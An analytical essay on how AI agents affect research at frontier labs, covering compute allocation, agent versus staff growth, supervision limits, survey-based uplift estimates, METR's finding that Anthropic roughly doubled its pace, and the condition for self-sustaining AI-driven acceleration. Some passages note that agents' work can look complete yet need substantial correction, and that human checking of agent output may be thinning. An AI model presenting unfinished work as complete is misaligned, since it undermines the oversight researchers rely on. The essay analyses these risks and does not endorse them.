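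G/E = b^(σ − 1)

where b is how much research work agents do per chip, relative to a starting point at which an equal split is best. The next table shows what happens when better models make agents ten times as productive per chip (b = 10).

| σ | Best share of chips for agents | Output if the split stays equal | Output at the best split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24% | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 1 | 50% | 3.2 | 3.2 |
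| 2 | 91% | 4.3 | 5.5 |

If research labour and experiments are complements, a lab should give its agents fewer chips as they improve. A quarter of the chips is then enough to supply all the thinking that the experiments can use, and the rest are more useful for running experiments. If labour and experiments are substitutes, the lab should move almost all its chips to agents.

A wrong guess in one direction costs much more than in the other. A lab that gives agents 91 percent of its chips when σ is really 0.5 ends up with about a third of its original output, even though its agents are ten times better. A lab that gives them 24 percent when σ is really 2 still nearly triples its output. Without a good estimate of σ, it is safer to keep plenty of chips for experiments. (People supply labour without using chips, so a lab with a large staff would give agents somewhat less in every case.)

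This choice becomes more pressing for labs as chips and software get better at running agents in particular. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the growth in capacity for running agents at 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for compute capacity. That difference alone makes b about 1.8 times as high. The best share for agents would fall from 50 to 43 percent if σ is 0.5, or rise to 64 percent if σ is 2.

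OpenAI appears to have shifted chips towards research agents in 2026, and its researchers said they would give up some of their compute to keep their agents. This could be because the company treats labour as a substitute for experiments, but agents also learned to do new tasks in that period, which would lead a lab to give them more chips whatever the value of σ.

A lab could use its own accounts to tell whether it treats research labour (people and agents together) and experiments as substitutes or complements. If labour gets cheaper relative to experiments, a growing labour share of the research budget indicates substitutes, and a shrinking share indicates complements. The lab has actual figures for every month, whereas Whitfill and Wu had to infer this from outside with a single ratio for research compute.

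## Agent growth compared with staff growth at frontier labs

A lab can add agents much faster than staff. The total staff of frontier labs has roughly doubled or tripled each year, which is fast for companies with thousands of employees. At OpenAI, agents' running time per researcher rose elevenfold in five months. The effect on research output depends on how valuable an agent's time is and how much human time each agent takes up.

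### How fast the labs are hiring

OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in March 2026 and planned to have 8,000 by the end of the year, according to The Slop, a website that relays a Financial Times report. The newspaper got its information from two people who knew of the plan. Meeting the target would require OpenAI's staff to grow at an annual rate of a little over twofold.

Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that total staff at frontier labs grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. Whitfill and Wu's data show growth in the same range at OpenAI and Anthropic between 2022 and 2024. The two estimates cover overlapping periods and companies, so their agreement is only modest confirmation. Google DeepMind is harder to compare with OpenAI or Anthropic because it can draw on engineers elsewhere in Google.

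All these figures count all employees. Cunningham and colleagues warn that total headcount doesn't necessarily track the number of researchers, and want labs to publish staff numbers by role and seniority. OpenAI's planned hires include salespeople and specialists who help businesses use its products, as well as engineers and researchers.

Job advertisements suggest that research staff may have grown more slowly than total staff. OODA Loop's *The OpenAI Talent Exodus Gives Rivals an Opening* (2024) cites data from Lightcast, which tracks job postings. General research roles fell from 23 percent of OpenAI's postings in 2021 to 4.4 percent in 2024. If a hypothetical company with 1,000 employees, 300 of them researchers, doubled in size and 4.4 percent of the new employees were researchers, its research staff would grow by only about 15 percent.

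But job postings are an imperfect guide to hiring, because a lab may recruit well-known researchers without advertising and many people with engineering titles mainly do research. Still, growth of two- to threefold a year looks more like an upper estimate for research staff than a central one.

A lab can increase the human work on one research area faster than hiring alone would allow by reassigning existing researchers. OpenAI attributes the 77 percent rise in documented work on safety and alignment between January and September 2026 to both new hires and existing researchers who changed focus, though only the new hires added to its total research labour.

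Headcount also understates the effect of departures, because it stays the same when a new graduate replaces a research leader. The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026) reports that Jerry Tworek, a vice-president of research, and other senior staff left OpenAI after it moved resources from long-term research to its chatbot.

### What limits hiring

Frontier labs compete for many of the same people. When OpenAI hires a researcher from Google DeepMind, OpenAI's headcount rises without adding to the industry's total. No lab can grow its research staff 2.5-fold a year for long, because one that started with 1,000 researchers would need 9.5 million after ten years.

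Pay is a smaller obstacle for a lab that already spends heavily on chips, but it isn't trivial. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If that share applied to a whole research budget, tripling the staff at constant pay would raise the budget by two thirds. Competition for scarce researchers would probably also push up pay, and the lab might have to give existing staff the same rise.

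Rapid growth also leaves a lab with many newcomers. If a lab triples its staff in a year and nobody leaves, two thirds of its employees at the end of the year will have joined during that year. If it grew at a steady rate, about a quarter will have joined in the last three months. If people do half as much useful work in their first three months as they do later, the lab loses 12 percent of its capacity, before counting the time experienced colleagues spend teaching them.

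New staff also need managers. With one manager for every eight people, the 3,500 employees OpenAI planned to add would need more than 400. The company could promote experienced researchers, but they would then have less time for research.

Sceptics of AI-driven research argue that if engineering time were the main thing holding research back, labs would already have hired mid-level engineers until it no longer was. They conclude that agents doing the same work would also add little, and would use chips that experiments need. The argument has some force, but a lab may turn down an engineer because of the training and management that person requires. An agent that needs less of both can be worth running for work that would not justify a hire.

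### The claim of 25-fold growth

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) compare the growth of human and AI research effort worldwide. Human research effort grows by about 4 percent a year. They argue that if current trends continued until AI research effort matched human effort, AI effort would then grow at least 25-fold a year.

The 25-fold annual growth in the number of agents is the product of two growth rates. The hardware available for running models grows about 2.5-fold a year, which *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes as a very rough estimate. Each year, efficiency improvements also let the same hardware run about ten times as many copies of a model at a given level of capability.

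Prices provide the main evidence for the factor of ten. GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens in late 2022. By early 2025, a faster and better model cost about $0.04, one five-hundredth as much. That is a fall of about eightfold a year if it took three years, or about 22-fold a year if it took two. A factor of ten is a reasonable round number, although prices also reflect competition and profit margins.

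Trends in training support the same factor less directly. MacAskill and Moorhouse combine Epoch AI's figure of 4.5-fold yearly growth in training compute with a threefold yearly improvement in algorithmic efficiency, which gives 13.5-fold yearly growth in effective training compute. As a rough rule, doubling effective training compute halves the cost of running a model of a given capability, so a tenfold yearly fall in that cost is plausible.

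| Quantity | Growth per year | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 4.5-fold | Epoch AI's estimates for notable models since 2010 |
| Algorithmic efficiency in training | 3-fold | Falling compute needed for the same performance |
| Inference efficiency | 10-fold | Falling prices, supported by the two trends above |
| Inference compute | 2.5-fold | Rough estimate of growth in hardware |
| Number of AI researchers, in effect | 25-fold | Inference efficiency times inference compute |
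| Human research effort | 1.04-fold | Our World in Data's figures on researchers worldwide |

The growth rate of training compute is uncertain. Epoch AI's 90 percent confidence interval for 2022 to 2024 runs from 1.5-fold to 11.8-fold a year.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also say that AI labour is growing more than 500 times faster than human labour. They are comparing yearly percentage increases. AI research effort grows 25-fold a year, an increase of 2,400 percent, which is 600 times the 4 percent increase in human effort. At these rates, AI research effort doubles every 2.6 months and human effort every 17.7 years, so AI growth is about 80 times as fast when measured by doubling time.

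The condition about matching human effort matters because rapid growth in a small quantity initially adds little. Suppose AI research effort is worth 1 percent of human effort. A year of 25-fold growth brings it to 25 percent, and total effort rises by only 28 percent. In the second year, total effort rises more than fivefold. MacAskill and Moorhouse's growth rate is therefore of little use for predicting next year's research unless one also knows how much useful work AI does now.

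They consider 25-fold conservative. It leaves out improvements made after the main training run, which Anthropic has informally put at threefold a year and which would raise the figure to 75-fold. It also assumes that labs use all progress to run more copies of equally capable models rather than fewer, better ones. However, they expect growth in effective training compute to slow to about fivefold a year over the coming decade. If growth in inference efficiency also slowed to fivefold and hardware kept growing 2.5-fold, the 25-fold figure would fall to 12.5-fold.

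One objection to the comparison is that it credits AI agents with every improvement in chips and software but counts human researchers only by headcount, even though they also get more compute and better tools each year. Defenders reply that compute and software can be turned directly into more AI agents, but can only help existing human researchers.

Both points are right, but higher human productivity would probably narrow the gap rather than reverse it. If better tools made every human researcher 30 percent more productive each year, human research effort would grow 1.35-fold a year instead of 1.04-fold. For it to grow 25-fold, the average researcher would have to become 24 times as productive every year. But if the better tools are AI agents, the same improvement could be counted as both AI labour and human productivity, so a fair comparison has to assign it to only one side.

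### The same comparison for one lab

Agent growth at a frontier lab is better compared with growth in the lab's own staff, which has been far faster than the 4 percent a year for research staff worldwide. The next table compares three possible rates of agent growth with an assumed staff growth rate of 2.5-fold a year, the middle of the estimated range. If the number of agents triples in a year, for example, the number of agents per employee rises by a factor of 1.2.

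| Source of agent growth | Growth in agents per year | Growth in agents per employee |
|---|---|---|
| Compute spending, at OpenAI's rate | 3-fold | 1.2-fold |
| Capacity for running agents, from Epoch AI | 4.6-fold | 1.8-fold |
| More hardware and cheaper inference, from MacAskill and Moorhouse | 25-fold | 10-fold |

If a lab only adds chips, its number of agents hardly grows faster than its staff. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, and using that rate gives much the same result. The number of agents grows much faster than staff only if each agent needs less computing power or agents get a larger share of the chips.

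Even at 25-fold growth, agent labour in such a lab would double about 3.5 times as fast as staff, not 80 times. The ratio might be higher if research staff grows more slowly than total staff, as the job postings suggest.

The factor of ten for efficiency also applies to models at a fixed level of capability. A lab that always gives its researchers the newest model may use much of the gain to run a larger model, or one that reasons for longer. The number of agents might then grow only as fast as the lab's supply of chips, and the rest of the gain would raise q. Counting both a tenfold increase in agents and the full gain in their ability would count the same progress twice.

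OpenAI's recent growth was much faster than any rate in the table. Agent running time per researcher rose elevenfold in five months, equivalent to more than 300-fold a year. That pace could not last, because much of the growth probably came from giving agents more of the existing chips. If the number of researchers also grew, at an annual rate of two- to threefold, the total running time of OpenAI's agents rose about 15- to 18-fold in those five months.

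### What researchers would give up for their agents

Converting this running time into human work requires a measure of its value. The closest measure OpenAI has published is its trade-off survey, in which respondents valued three months of coding agents at a median of 40 percent of headcount or 30 percent of compute.

If the respondents are right about headcount, agents multiply the team's labour by 1/0.6, or 1.67. The earlier estimate of q based on their answer, about 0.13 in the hypothetical lab, assumed that a smaller team also has fewer agents. If the remaining people took over all the agents, q would be 0.08.

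The compute answer allows a check on the headcount answer. Suppose research output is proportional to L^a · E^(1−a), where L is labour, E is experiment compute and a is the weight on labour. Agents then multiply output by 1.67^a according to the headcount answer, and by (1/0.7)^(1−a) according to the compute answer. These factors are equal, at about 1.23, when a is 0.41. So if the two answers are consistent, researchers think agents raise their team's output by roughly 23 percent.

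The estimate hardly depends on how easily labour and compute substitute for each other. It is 26 percent if the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 0.5, and 22 percent if σ is 2. The weight of 0.41 is close to the figure of about a third that Ho and Whitfill derived from labs' spending. This agreement may be a coincidence, because the calculation treats two medians as if they came from one typical person, and it's unclear whether respondents counted the chips that run agents as part of their team's compute.

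Not all the researchers had plenty of compute. OpenAI's researchers apply to top executives for computing credits, according to The Irish Times. People close to the company said in early 2026 that researchers who didn't work on language models often got no credits or too few to test their ideas. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, disputed that long-term research was losing out and said it still accounted for most of the company's compute. A team with barely enough chips for its main experiment might have to abandon it after losing 30 percent of them, while a team with spare chips might give them up easily. A median doesn't show which kind of team gave which answer.

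The headcount answer depends on which colleagues respondents imagined losing. If they imagined losing the least productive 40 percent, who might do only a quarter of the work, their answer would imply that agents multiply the team's labour by 1.33 instead of 1.67. In the hypothetical lab, q would fall to about 0.07.

The three-month limit matters too. A team that has organised its work around agents would need time to adjust to losing them, so it might give up a lot to avoid the disruption. It might give up much less to get agents if it had never had them. A team can also neglect mentoring and long-term projects for three months with little visible harm, which makes colleagues look easier to spare than they are.

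Respondents didn't have to make the trade or pay for the agents. If each member of a ten-person team costs the lab $4,000 a day, as in the earlier example, giving up four people saves $16,000 a day. Agents for the other six cost $14,400 a day at October's median spending of $2,400 per person, but at least $19,560 at the estimated average. So at list prices, the lab would save little or lose money on a trade that its researchers like.

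Sampling adds further uncertainty. Even if the 101 respondents were a random sample of OpenAI's researchers, the true median could plausibly lie anywhere from about the 41st to the 61st answer when ranked by size. It could be lower still if keen users of agents were more likely to respond.

The poll relayed by Infobae is also small: 27 of 28 researchers chose the latest internal model over a mid-career engineer with an older model. If the sample were random, at least 82 percent of all researchers would probably agree. Choosing between two kinds of help is easier than naming a percentage, which gives the poll an advantage over the trade-off survey. But someone who finds the model slightly better gives the same answer as someone who finds it ten times better.

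The two sets of answers are consistent only if an additional engineer is worth less than an average member of the team. According to the headcount answer, agents add the equivalent of 0.67 of a colleague per researcher. Nearly all the researchers prefer the latest model to an engineer, so the engineer must be worth less than 0.67 of a colleague to them, even with the older model's help. That is plausible, since the engineer also needs briefing and the team may already have enough engineers. Researchers can therefore prefer the model to an engineer even if it doesn't do a full researcher's work.

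The surveys are reasonable evidence that agents are much more than a convenience to researchers. They also make it hard to believe that an hour of agent time is worth nearly as much as an hour of a researcher's, because researchers who thought so would give up far more than 40 percent of their colleagues. If q were 1 and there were eight agent-workdays for every human workday, a team could lose almost nine tenths of its people and still match its old output.

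### More staff or more agents

With five agent-workdays for every human workday and a q of 0.1, the hypothetical lab's total work is 1.5. Tripling its staff while keeping the same number of agents raises the total to 3.5, or 2.3 times the original. Tripling its agents instead raises it to 2.5, or 1.7 times the original. Multiplying its agents by eleven raises it to 6.5, or 4.3 times the original.

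The table repeats the calculation for other values of q. Each figure is the factor by which the lab's total work rises.

| Change | q = 0.05 | q = 0.1 | q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three times the staff | 2.6 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Three times the agents | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Eleven times the agents | 3.0 | 4.3 | 8.1 |
| Three times the staff and eleven times the agents | 4.6 | 5.7 | 8.7 |

At q = 0.1, people do two thirds of the work, so a given percentage increase in staff is worth twice as much as the same increase in agents. The lab would need five times as many agents to gain as much as it would from tripling its staff. At q = 0.5, agents do more than 70 percent of the work, so a given percentage increase in agents is worth more than the same increase in staff.

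OpenAI's agents started from a much lower base than in the elevenfold row, so that row does not estimate what happened there. Between May and October, the agents' running time rose from about 0.7 to 8 agent-workdays per human working day. At a constant q of 0.1, total work per researcher rose from 1.07 to 1.8, or 1.7-fold. A staff growing two- to threefold a year would have grown by between a third and three fifths in the same five months. So even during the fastest growth in agent use on record at the company, hiring could have contributed nearly as much as agents did.

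Assuming a constant q also tends to overstate the agents' contribution, because researchers presumably gave them the most suitable tasks first. If the additional agent-workdays in the hypothetical lab had a q of only 0.03, the elevenfold rise would double total work instead of multiplying it by 4.3.

The additive model also assumes that agents can do a large enough share of the lab's tasks. After an elevenfold rise at q = 0.1, agents would supply 85 percent of the lab's labour, so they would have to be able to do at least 85 percent of its tasks. If they could do only half, and research needed its tasks in fixed proportions, total work could not exceed 2. An elevenfold rise in agents would then increase total work by a third, while tripling the staff would still increase it 2.3-fold. Labs therefore can't judge the value of hiring from q alone, because new staff are worth most when they can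 do work that agents cannot.

### If new agents need supervisors

So far, q has been net of the time people spend supervising agents. This is enough to calculate the value of a few more agents, but it leaves out the limit on people's hours. If each agent-workday takes half an hour of human attention, someone who works eight hours can supervise at most 16 agent-workdays, with no time left for anything else.

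Supervising five agent-workdays, which means briefing the agents and checking their results, takes the hypothetical lab's staff 2.5 hours of each eight-hour workday. Tripling the agents raises this to 7.5 hours, which just fits in the day. Eleven times as many agents would need 27.5 hours. The lab could supervise at most 16 agent-workdays per human workday, at which point total work would be 2.6, or 1.7 times the original amount.

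In general, if supervising an agent-workday takes a fraction v of a human workday, the most agent labour a lab can use is

K = H/v

where H is again the number of human workdays and K the number of agent-workdays. Once a lab has reached this limit, agents can grow only as fast as staff unless v falls. Supporting the elevenfold rise with half an hour of supervision per agent-workday would take 3.4 times as many people. At the rates at which labs have grown, hiring them would take between 13 and 21 months.

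Reducing supervision is much faster if agents are reliable enough. At nine minutes per agent-workday instead of 30, the existing staff could almost supervise the elevenfold number of agents, though they would still have no time for other work. If staff grew 2.5-fold in a year and the supervision each agent needs halved, the lab could use five times as many agents.

OpenAI's heavy agent users probably already spend less than half an hour on each eight-hour agent workday. More than a tenth of its researchers had at least 16 agents running at their daily peaks, and at half an hour per agent, keeping 16 going for eight hours would take a researcher's whole day. These users may rely on agents that direct other agents, assign long tasks that need little attention, or check the work less than they should. The published figures don't distinguish between these possibilities, which have very different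 effects on the quality of the research.

TechRadar reports that agents' work can look complete and still need substantial correction, which limits how far a lab can currently cut supervision safely. Having other agents check the work saves human time, but an agent running on the same model may miss the same mistakes.

The need for supervision can make hiring more attractive, even when agents are plentiful. In the hypothetical lab at its limit, each new person can supervise 16 agent-workdays, so one more human workday adds 2.6 to total work instead of 1. This may be one reason a lab would keep hiring researchers while its agent use rises sharply, although OpenAI's hiring plan also includes many jobs outside research.

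A new employee can't supervise many agents from the first day. Checking an agent's change to a training program requires knowing how the program should behave, and some of that knowledge is held only by people who have worked on it. In a lab whose staff has tripled in a year, the experienced minority has to train the newcomers while checking the agents' hardest work.

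## Whether more research work has sped up AI progress

Extra research work speeds up AI progress only if it leads to better models, and it may not. Staff may overestimate how much agents help them, much of the extra code may be of little use, and the extra experiments may find nothing that improves a model.

### How much people say agents help

The uplift from AI is the factor by which it raises a person's or team's output or speed. Nearly all recent figures come from asking people, who can be badly wrong. In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial in which chance decided when 16 experienced open-source developers could use AI. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI made them less productive, but the developers didn't notice. METR reports that, on average, they overestimated the time AI saved them by 40 percentage points. This is equivalent to believing that AI cut a task's time by 20 percent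 when it added 20 percent.

Today's agents are far more capable than the tools in that trial, so the trial is now useful mainly as a warning about self-reports. Newer trials are hard to run because the better AI gets, the more productivity people lose by working without it.

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers and academics. It asked how much faster they worked with AI and how much more value they created, because speed can rise much more than value. For example, a researcher who uses AI to build a data dashboard in one hour instead of ten has worked ten times as fast, but if the dashboard was never worth ten hours, the project has gained much less than nine hours of work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but creating only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR phrased the value question.

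Even the reported gains in value may be too high. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed took part, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to respond. METR's staff, who know about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could see the published work of two, and concluded that both had exaggerated.

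Anthropic's staff report larger gains. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, they put their productivity gain at roughly fourfold. METR describes the source as a Slack poll of 130 people. By October, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model reported a gain of around 12-fold, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* That is twice what staff had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5.

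Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos* (2026) reports that METR considers these polls very weak evidence, partly because people answered without much thought. It also points out that a gain for one person is not the same as a gain for the company. If agents speed up 55 percent of a lab's research work 12-fold and leave the rest unchanged, the task-share formula gives an overall speedup of only about two times.

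### Code, experiments and review

A lab can count code and experiments without relying on anyone's opinion. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that the lines of code each engineer merged into the company's shared code per day rose roughly eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Output of useful software probably rose less, because agents can write a long program where a short one would do, and some of the best changes to a program make it shorter.

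Someone also has to review the code. If an engineer spent an hour a day reading colleagues' changes in 2024, reading eight times as much at the same speed would take eight hours. If engineers could spare only three hours and the lab required them to read every line, merged code could rise only threefold, however fast agents wrote it. An eightfold rise therefore suggests that people skim or skip much of the new code, or that agents review it. Either removes the delay, but an uncaught bug can ruin an experiment weeks later, and the count of merged lines doesn't reflect the lost time.

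OpenAI reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter rose through 2026 and in August reached its highest level since tracking began in January 2025. The rise coincided with wider use of Codex, but OpenAI's compute also grew significantly over the period, and researchers with more compute would have run more experiments even without agents. A lab could partly separate the two causes by comparing teams whose compute stayed the same but whose use of agents rose by different amounts.

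More experiments help most if researchers also choose them well. Anthropic has compared the decisions that Claude and human researchers make during AI research. Mythos Preview did better than the humans in 64 percent of cases in April 2026, up from 50 percent for Claude models released in 2025, though Anthropic was testing its own product.

Faster progress should be visible to outsiders in published research on algorithms. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) found no appreciable acceleration in the public record of algorithmic optimisation as of August. This surprised METR because, in January, Yuksekgonul and colleagues had reported beating the best known results on all five optimisation problems they tried, using a simple model and very little computing power. If records were that easy to beat, many others should have fallen too.

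One possible explanation is that agents quickly find the easy improvements on each problem and then stall, as in the apple-picking model. Another is that the most valuable improvements never become public. AI labs have often announced that their own tools found ways to make their systems more efficient, but outsiders can rarely check how large the gains were.

### The pace of progress across the industry

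According to Epoch AI, the best score on its index has risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. The spread of research agents since then has hardly changed that rate.

Epoch AI dates an earlier 90 percent acceleration in the index to April 2024, when agents did little research, and links it to reasoning models and labs' growing use of reinforcement learning. So a new training method can nearly double the pace of progress on its own. Anyone crediting agents for an acceleration in a lab's scores in 2026 first has to rule out a similar cause.

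*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports OpenAI's own figure of 16.4 points a year. That is only 17 percent higher than Epoch AI's figure, so it is weak evidence of any acceleration.

In spring 2026, Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress much. The strongest evidence of a larger speedup has come from inside Anthropic.

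### Anthropic's acceleration

METR staff worked at Anthropic from August to October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free tokens for the work.

METR concluded in November that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

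Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowers METR's estimate to 1.4. METR offers two possible explanations for the drop. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

The estimate also depends partly on models that Anthropic has not released. thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that with public models alone, one could still argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace had not otherwise changed. The internal models make that much harder to argue, but including them also makes the estimate depend heavily on a few recent scores.

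Anthropic had already told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in a private version of the same report. Its central estimate was just below 2, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it called a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that report. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5 then gave an acceleration of at least 1.5, and the one for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models.

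METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. AI alone would then have sped up Anthropic's progress by a factor of about 1.7 if the total speedup is 1.9, or 1.8 if it is METR's rounder figure of 2. These central estimates fall just short of a doubling, but they are uncertain enough that AI alone may have doubled Anthropic's pace. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, believes Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy.

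METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. But it thinks that factors other than AI probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025, and that Anthropic's progress before then may have been unusually slow. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that much of the acceleration in Anthropic's public models came from catching up with the leaders. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. Their finding is compatible with METR's on training compute, because a lab can also spend more on staff, data and experiments.

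Outsiders can't settle the question of causes, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that neither METR's researchers nor Anthropic's are sure how to combine it. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, which is one reason to take the conclusion seriously.

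The index may also overstate progress in the abilities that research requires, because it covers tasks that are easy to check. Naam estimates that the task lengths inferred from index scores are 33 times as long as those OpenAI's agents can complete 80 percent of the time on real requests. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish between narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, and broad ones, which are useful in the wider economy. A lab's progress could speed up in narrow capabilities alone.

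### Why an acceleration can fade

As a field uses up its easier ideas, each further improvement takes more work. Cunningham and colleagues cite *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom and colleagues, 2020), which gives evidence that steady progress has required ever more research effort in industries as different as agriculture and semiconductors.

In the innovation model from earlier, with L researchers and technology at level A, the growth rate of technology is

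g = L^λ / A^β

so with the same number of researchers, growth slows as the technology improves. The ratio λ/β is the *return to research*, which is how many percent the technology eventually gains for each percent of extra research effort.

If λ and β are both 1 and a lab triples its research effort every year, its algorithmic efficiency also triples every year. Suppose agents suddenly double the lab's research effort, which then goes back to tripling every year. Efficiency at first improves at a rate of ninefold a year, but the rate falls to 3.7-fold after one year and 3.2-fold after two, close to the original threefold. The lab ends up about seven and a half months ahead of its old schedule and stays there.

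To stay at the doubled pace, the lab would have to increase its effort ninefold every year. Better agents could provide that growth if each generation raised research effort enough to produce an even better one.

### The feedback condition

Cunningham and colleagues work out how strong this loop must be for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. The condition is

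r × e × 6.5 > 1

where r is the return to research and e is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The number 6.5 links efficiency to the index. Across models, training with 1 percent more compute goes with a score about 0.065 points higher, and the paper assumes that 1 percent more algorithmic efficiency has the same effect.

The product on the left measures the strength of the loop, which is the size of each new gain relative to the one before it. If it is 0.5, a 1 percent gain in efficiency leads to better agents, which eventually find another 0.5 percent, then 0.25 percent, and so on, for a total of 2 percent. If it is 1 or more, the gains never die out.

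If the return to research is 1, the condition holds when each index point adds at least 15 percent to research effort (1/6.5 = 0.15). Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so to meet the condition, switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 would have had to make Anthropic at least 15 percent more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain by comparing the fourfold uplift from the Mythos Preview poll with the 16-point gap between Opus 4.8 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released with its first coding agent in February 2025. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, well below 15 percent. The strength of the loop is then about 0.56.

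### How reliable are the numbers?

The fourfold uplift is probably too high. The next table shows the effect of other values, again spread over 16 points with a return to research of 1.

| Uplift | Gain per index point | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold (METR's survey, low end) | 2% | 0.14 |
| 2-fold (METR's survey, high end) | 4% | 0.28 |
| 4-fold (Mythos Preview poll) | 9% | 0.56 |
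| 12-fold (Anthropic staff, October) | 17% | 1.01 |

The 16-point gap in the last row is probably too small, because the internal models staff used in October were presumably further ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With a 25-point gap, for example, a 12-fold uplift would put the loop at 0.65. The fourfold estimate has a similar mismatch, because its uplift comes from Mythos Preview and its score from Opus 4.8.

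All of these values are also based on the assumption that a gain in people's productivity raises research effort equally. If labour has a weight of only about a third in research, as Ho and Whitfill's figures suggest, a fourfold gain in labour raises research effort 1.6-fold. That is 3 percent per point, which lowers the loop's value to 0.19.

However, an average over 16 points can hide a recent increase. Cunningham and colleagues believe that the gain per point has been rising. In the two Anthropic polls, the reported uplift tripled, from fourfold in April to 12-fold in October. If the company's models gained 7 points in those six months, each point added 17 percent, which is above the threshold. If they gained 14, each point added 8 percent. METR's respondents expected a slower rise, from twofold in March 2026 to 2.5-fold a year later. At 14 points a year, that is less than 2 percent per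 point.

The return to research is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple every year, and they divide the first growth rate by the second to get a return of 1. They also list other estimates of efficiency growth. The table shows how each would change the threshold if research effort still tripled every year.

| What the estimate covers | Efficiency gain per year | Return to research | Effort each index point must add |
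|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, small models | 1.5-fold | 0.4 | 42% |
| Pre-training, frontier models | 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 18% |
| Pre-training, the paper's choice | 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| All stages of training, lower estimate | 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 13% |
| All stages of training, higher estimate | 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

With the tenfold estimate, the threshold drops below 9 percent, and the loop would already sustain itself if the fourfold uplift were accurate. The paper's conclusion that the loop does not yet sustain itself is therefore no more reliable than its figure for algorithmic progress. I think it more likely that the uplift estimate is too high than that the threshold is as low as 7 percent, but the second possibility is serious.

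Growth in research effort may also have changed since the threefold estimate, which is based on staff and chips before labs used many agents. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement in July that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year while efficiency still only triples, the return is below 1 and the threshold is higher. But the method assumes steady growth, so it works badly when agent use is growing so quickly.

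A rough check gives more support to the figure of 6.5. If efficiency triples and training compute grows 4.5-fold each year, the figure implies an annual gain of about 17 points, compared with the 14 that Epoch AI observes. Lowering the figure to match the observed gain would raise the threshold from 15 to about 19 percent. The check can't show whether efficiency and compute have the same effect, which is doubtful if most algorithmic progress depends on scale.

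### Faster progress below the threshold

A feedback loop that can't sustain itself can still speed up progress while labs keep adding people and chips. If the index rises 14 points a year and each point raises research effort by 9 percent, this multiplies research effort by about 3.4 every year, on top of the threefold growth from staff and chips. With a return to research of 1, efficiency would eventually improve tenfold a year instead of threefold, adding almost 8 points a year to the index.

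If labour's weight is only a third, efficiency would improve 4.5-fold a year and the index would gain an extra 2.6 points. This is close to the 2.4-point gap between OpenAI's trend and Epoch AI's, though the agreement may well be a coincidence. METR's doubling at Anthropic is therefore compatible with a loop strength below 1.

The condition also leaves out money. Better models bring in revenue and investment, which pay for more chips, and those chips make the next models better. Cunningham and colleagues treat this as a separate, slower loop. It could speed up progress even if the research loop alone stayed below the threshold.

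### If agents did all the research

In a 2025 report for Forethought, Eth and Davidson consider what would happen if AI could do all the research and the amount of hardware stayed fixed. Software that runs twice as efficiently would let the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, who would then look for further improvements. Eth and Davidson find that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which would put the return to research above 1. In that case, each round of improvement would come faster than the last.

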